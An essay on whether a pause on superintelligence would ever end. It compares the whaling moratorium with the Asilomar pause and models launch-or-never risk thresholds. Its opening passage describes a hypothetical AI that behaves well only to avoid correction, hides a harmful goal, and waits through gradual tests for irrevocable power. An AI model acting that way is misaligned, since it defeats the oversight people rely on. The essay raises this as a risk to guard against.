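People could look for evidence other than behaviour, such as mathematical proof, which Plan A hopes its expert-level AIs will eventually make possible. But a proof establishes only the statement it proves. If researchers proved that a system never takes an action that its own model of the world predicts will kill someone, they still would not know whether the model predicts well, whether the hardware works as the proof assumes, or whether people would like the resulting world.

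Researchers could also study the system's internal mechanisms to identify its goals directly. If it behaves well only to avoid correction, there should be some trace of that reasoning inside it. But they would struggle to show that they had found every goal, since finding 50 harmless ones doesn't rule out a harmful 51st. A sovereign would also keep learning and might rewrite itself, so a description of its goals that was accurate at launch could be wrong ten years later.

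The remaining option is to extend the system's authority gradually, for example from one hospital to a region and then to a national health service. This would catch many ordinary mistakes while they are still small. But people can reverse every step except the last, and a system waiting for irrevocable power would behave well during all the earlier ones.

These methods are stronger together, because a hidden goal would have to escape all of them, but they still don't provide certainty. People could therefore never meet a rule that requires certainty, though they might one day meet one that requires the risk to be below 1%. Bostrom thinks that allowing a launch once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but that the criteria could be hard to specify precisely enough.

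A strict research ban could also prevent people from getting the evidence they would need to lift the ban. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post wants penalties for spreading AI discoveries and, if it becomes politically feasible, a ban on training new AI researchers. A Plan A author replied that restricting speech this way would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI risks and safety cases.

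### A moratorium that stayed and one that ended

In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, through which governments regulate whaling, voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985/86 season. The commission's *The 'moratorium'* mentions two reasons: scientific uncertainty made it hard to agree on safe catches, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all.

The rule that banned commercial whaling required an assessment of the ban's effects "by 1990 at the latest", after which the whaling commission would consider other catch limits (quoted in California Coastal Commission, 2010). Morishita and Goodman (2011), in *The IWC moratorium on commercial whaling was not a value judgment*, argue that nobody intended the ban to be permanent. Morishita has represented Japan, a whaling country, at the commission, but the rule's wording supports their claim.

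The commission's scientists spent more than eight years developing a method for setting safe catch limits for plentiful stocks, and the commission accepted it. But members had also agreed that whaling could not resume without an inspection scheme. This was reasonable, because Soviet whalers had secretly killed far more whales than they reported.

A working group on the scheme began in 1994. Its members argued about how many ships should carry international observers, who would pay for the observers, and whether to keep a DNA register of every whale killed. In 2004 the commission's chair proposed a package that would limit whaling to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments objected that its checks were too weak, and others objected to any link between an inspection scheme and the end of the ban.

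The ban on commercial whaling has lasted 40 years, and lifting it takes a three-quarters majority. A Japanese proposal to do so in 2005 received 23 votes, with 29 against. In 2006 the working group reported an impasse and couldn't recommend any further joint work. *Another close call for the whaling moratorium* (Herro) reports that members voted 33 to 32 that year for a resolution calling the ban "no longer necessary", far short of the three-quarters needed to end it. In 2018 the commission declared that it would protect whales in perpetuity, and Japan announced that it was leaving. The latest attempt to reopen the question failed in October 2026, when its supporters' draft resolution was no longer under consideration by the end of the meeting, according to *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (Kessler, 2026).

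The pause on recombinant DNA research was much shorter. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genetic material from different organisms. The group worried, for example, that bacteria carrying genes from cancer viruses might escape and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment rules.

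Under the rules, experiments judged riskier required more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside them, and those judged most dangerous remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience suggested that the early fears had been exaggerated.

| | Whaling | Recombinant DNA | Launching a sovereign |
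|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Governments, most of them without a whaling industry | Mostly scientists in the field | Probably governments and some public body |
| What happens if they disagree | The ban continues | Individual scientists can resume, because the pause is voluntary | The capability ceiling continues |
| Can it resume in parts? | Yes, one whale stock at a time | Yes, one type of experiment at a time | No, although tests can be gradual |
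| Objections even if it is safe | Common | Rare at Asilomar | Probably common |

Most of the people at Asilomar wanted the research to continue and only had to agree on how to do it safely. But many members of the whaling commission opposed whaling even where it didn't threaten a stock's survival. Better science dealt with the uncertainty about catches but not with this moral objection, so meeting a technical condition wasn't enough to end the ban.

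A pause on superintelligence will probably be more like the whaling ban, because governments would need broad agreement to end it and many people would dislike a sovereign however safe it was. Bostrom thinks a government moratorium is more likely to last too long if a mass movement stigmatises the whole idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is awkward for a two-stage plan, because governments may not agree to a strong pause without a mass movement.

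The whaling ban has also survived some countries openly hunting whales. Norway objected to the ban and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, as the Environmental Investigation Agency notes, and Japan resumed after leaving the commission. Neither country ended the ban for everyone else by doing so. But if one country left an AI agreement and launched a sovereign, it would decide for the whole world. A blocked majority in an AI agreement would therefore be much more dangerous than one in the whaling commission.

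### Always one more year

Officials may keep postponing a launch even if they sincerely intend to go ahead eventually. Bostrom compares them to someone who has resolved to swim but hesitates at the edge of cold water. Ordinary impatience would explain the hesitation only if the swimmer discounted the future by about 50% a minute. Similarly, people might be willing to launch in five years, then want another five-year delay when the time comes.

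This can happen even when nobody is inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy enough to gain from waiting a few more decades, each new group will have good reasons to delay. Bostrom's example is a leadership that is neither very old nor very sick. That doesn't fit the current leaders of the US and China well, since Donald Trump is 80 and Xi Jinping is 73. But younger leaders could also prefer delay, because a failed launch would be catastrophic and one more year of waiting would hardly affect them.

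Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement if several groups could launch a superintelligence. He worries more about a single dominant actor, or an international body with broad discretion over the timing. A two-stage plan deliberately suppresses that competition and may well create such a body.

Compulsory reviews would help only a little. The whaling rule required the commission to consider changing the limits, but not to change them. An AI treaty could require officials to vote and to state what evidence would change their minds. They could still vote for delay every time, but outsiders could see whether they kept changing what evidence they asked for.

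### Would a human-run world be enough?

Bostrom has long argued that permanent stagnation would be an existential catastrophe. Humanity would survive but never reach *technological maturity*, meaning close to the greatest control over nature that is physically possible. Most of humanity's potential would be lost, even if everyone led a pleasant life.

On this view, never reaching the second stage is far worse than reaching it after a long delay. Bostrom's 2003 argument could justify waiting more than 10 million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. A civilisation that waits that long can still have nearly all of its future, which permanent stagnation would rule out.

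People might still reach technological maturity without a sovereign, though slowly, by using task-limited AI under their own direction. A low limit on the AI's capability could make this impossible, but a limit near the level of top human experts might only make it take longer. Bostrom's argument therefore counts more clearly against permanent stagnation than against a permanent ban on sovereigns.

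Other people would be satisfied with a good human-run world even if it fell far short of maturity. In the forum discussion of Bostrom's timing paper, a reader pointed out that people have values his model omits, such as wanting to live in a world they understand, and Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. Some may also value self-government for its own sake. Because nobody could vote a sovereign out, it could leave them worse off in this respect even if it cured every disease.

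How much people value very long lives matters too. Bostrom rejects the "full cup" view that living much beyond 70 adds little to a person's life. He argues that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, which a superintelligence might remedy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value living longer, but provides little evidence about whether they would want another thousand years.

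### Launch or never

A simple calculation shows how much these values matter. Suppose research has stalled, so that waiting no longer makes a launch safer, and people must choose between launching now and never launching. When to launch while research is still making progress is a separate question.

Let *u* be the value of one year in the stable world, and let *h* be the yearly rate at which that world fails. It lasts 1/*h* years on average, so never launching is worth *u*/*h*. If a successful launch is worth *V*, a failed one is worth nothing, and the risk of failure is *p*, then launching is worth (1 − *p*)*V*. Never launching is better when

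*p* > 1 − *u*/(*hV*)

If *u* is 1, *V* is measured in years of life in the stable world. If *h* is also 1%, never launching is worth 100. Somebody who values a successful launch at 1,000 should prefer never launching only if the risk is above 90%. For somebody who values it at 120, the threshold is about 17%.

The table gives the highest acceptable launch risk for other values.

| Yearly failure rate of the stable world | Value of never launching | *V* = 120 | *V* = 1,000 | *V* = 10,000 |
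|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29 | 76% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 17% | 90% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | Never launch | 0% | 90% |

At a failure rate of 1% and a launch risk of 50%, someone with *V* = 1,000 would favour a launch and someone with *V* = 120 would oppose it. If research then reduced the risk to 10%, both would favour a launch, though they would still disagree about values. But someone who valued success at less than 100 would refuse even a perfectly safe launch.

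The stable world's durability matters just as much. Cutting its failure rate from 1% to 0.1% makes never launching ten times as valuable, so a person with *V* = 1,000 then has nothing to gain from a launch. Improving life in the stable world also weakens the case for a launch. If better medicine doubled *u* without changing *V*, the threshold in the 90% case would fall to 80%.

Bostrom's 97% limit for launching now or never has the same form, with an individual's life expectancy of 40 years in place of *u*/*h* and 1,400 years in place of *V*. The limit falls only a little if people value extra years slightly less as their lives get longer. With a degree of risk aversion that Bostrom takes from health economics, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, and the limit is about 93%.

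The full cup view makes a bigger difference, because it could bring the limit close to 33%, the same limit as when success adds only 20 years of life. If life after the launch were also twice as good, that 33% limit would rise to 67%.

When *V* is very large, the formula can favour a launch that would almost certainly kill everyone. With *V* at one million and *h* at 1%, a launch with a 99.9% chance of killing everyone is worth 1,000, while never launching is worth only 100. Few people would accept that gamble. Anyone who rejects it has to deny either that success is worth so much or that expected value should decide whether to launch.

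Like the timing model, the formula treats a broken pause as a total loss. Suppose instead that whoever broke the pause launched a sovereign with a 30% chance of success. With *V* = 1,000 and *h* = 1%, never launching deliberately would then be worth 100 + 300 = 400, and the threshold would fall from 90% to 60%. But choosing "never" would mean leaving the launch to whoever broke the pause.

### Is it still a two-stage plan?

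Plan A's pause can continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, although Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. If the second stage may never come, such proposals could look like disguised plans for a permanent ban.

By the definition used so far, a two-stage plan only requires people to *consider* building a sovereign after making the world stable. They complete the plan even if they examine the evidence, debate what they want and decide against building one, but not if they never get around to the question.

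People who might still launch a sovereign superintelligence need to keep training alignment researchers and studying advanced systems. Those who have ruled out a launch could stop both, except for what they need to detect covert projects. Stopping would make it much harder for a later generation to reconsider.

Reducing the number of chips could suit both groups. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post criticises its shutdown scenario for letting chip factories keep expanding, and would rather shrink the factories and ban research into more efficient chips. If somebody then left the deal, the others would have as long as possible to negotiate a new one. Hidden stocks might also shrink, because chips wear out, owners sell them to buy-back programmes, and new managers may report what their predecessors hid. Even a deliberate restart might be safer with less computing power, since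 AI could not improve as quickly.

Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post questions whether people should aim to build superintelligence within a few decades. The commenter thinks humanity could be further from understanding alignment than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and would mostly leave the decision to smarter and wiser people in the future. This fits a two-stage plan as long as those people are still able to decide.

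An outsider could check whether the deferral is still temporary by asking officials which findings would lead them to approve a launch. If they can't name any, or if they add a new condition whenever researchers meet the old ones, they have adopted permanent deferral without saying so. It would also be a bad sign if the body responsible for the decision stopped meeting, or if nobody had funding to make the case for a launch.
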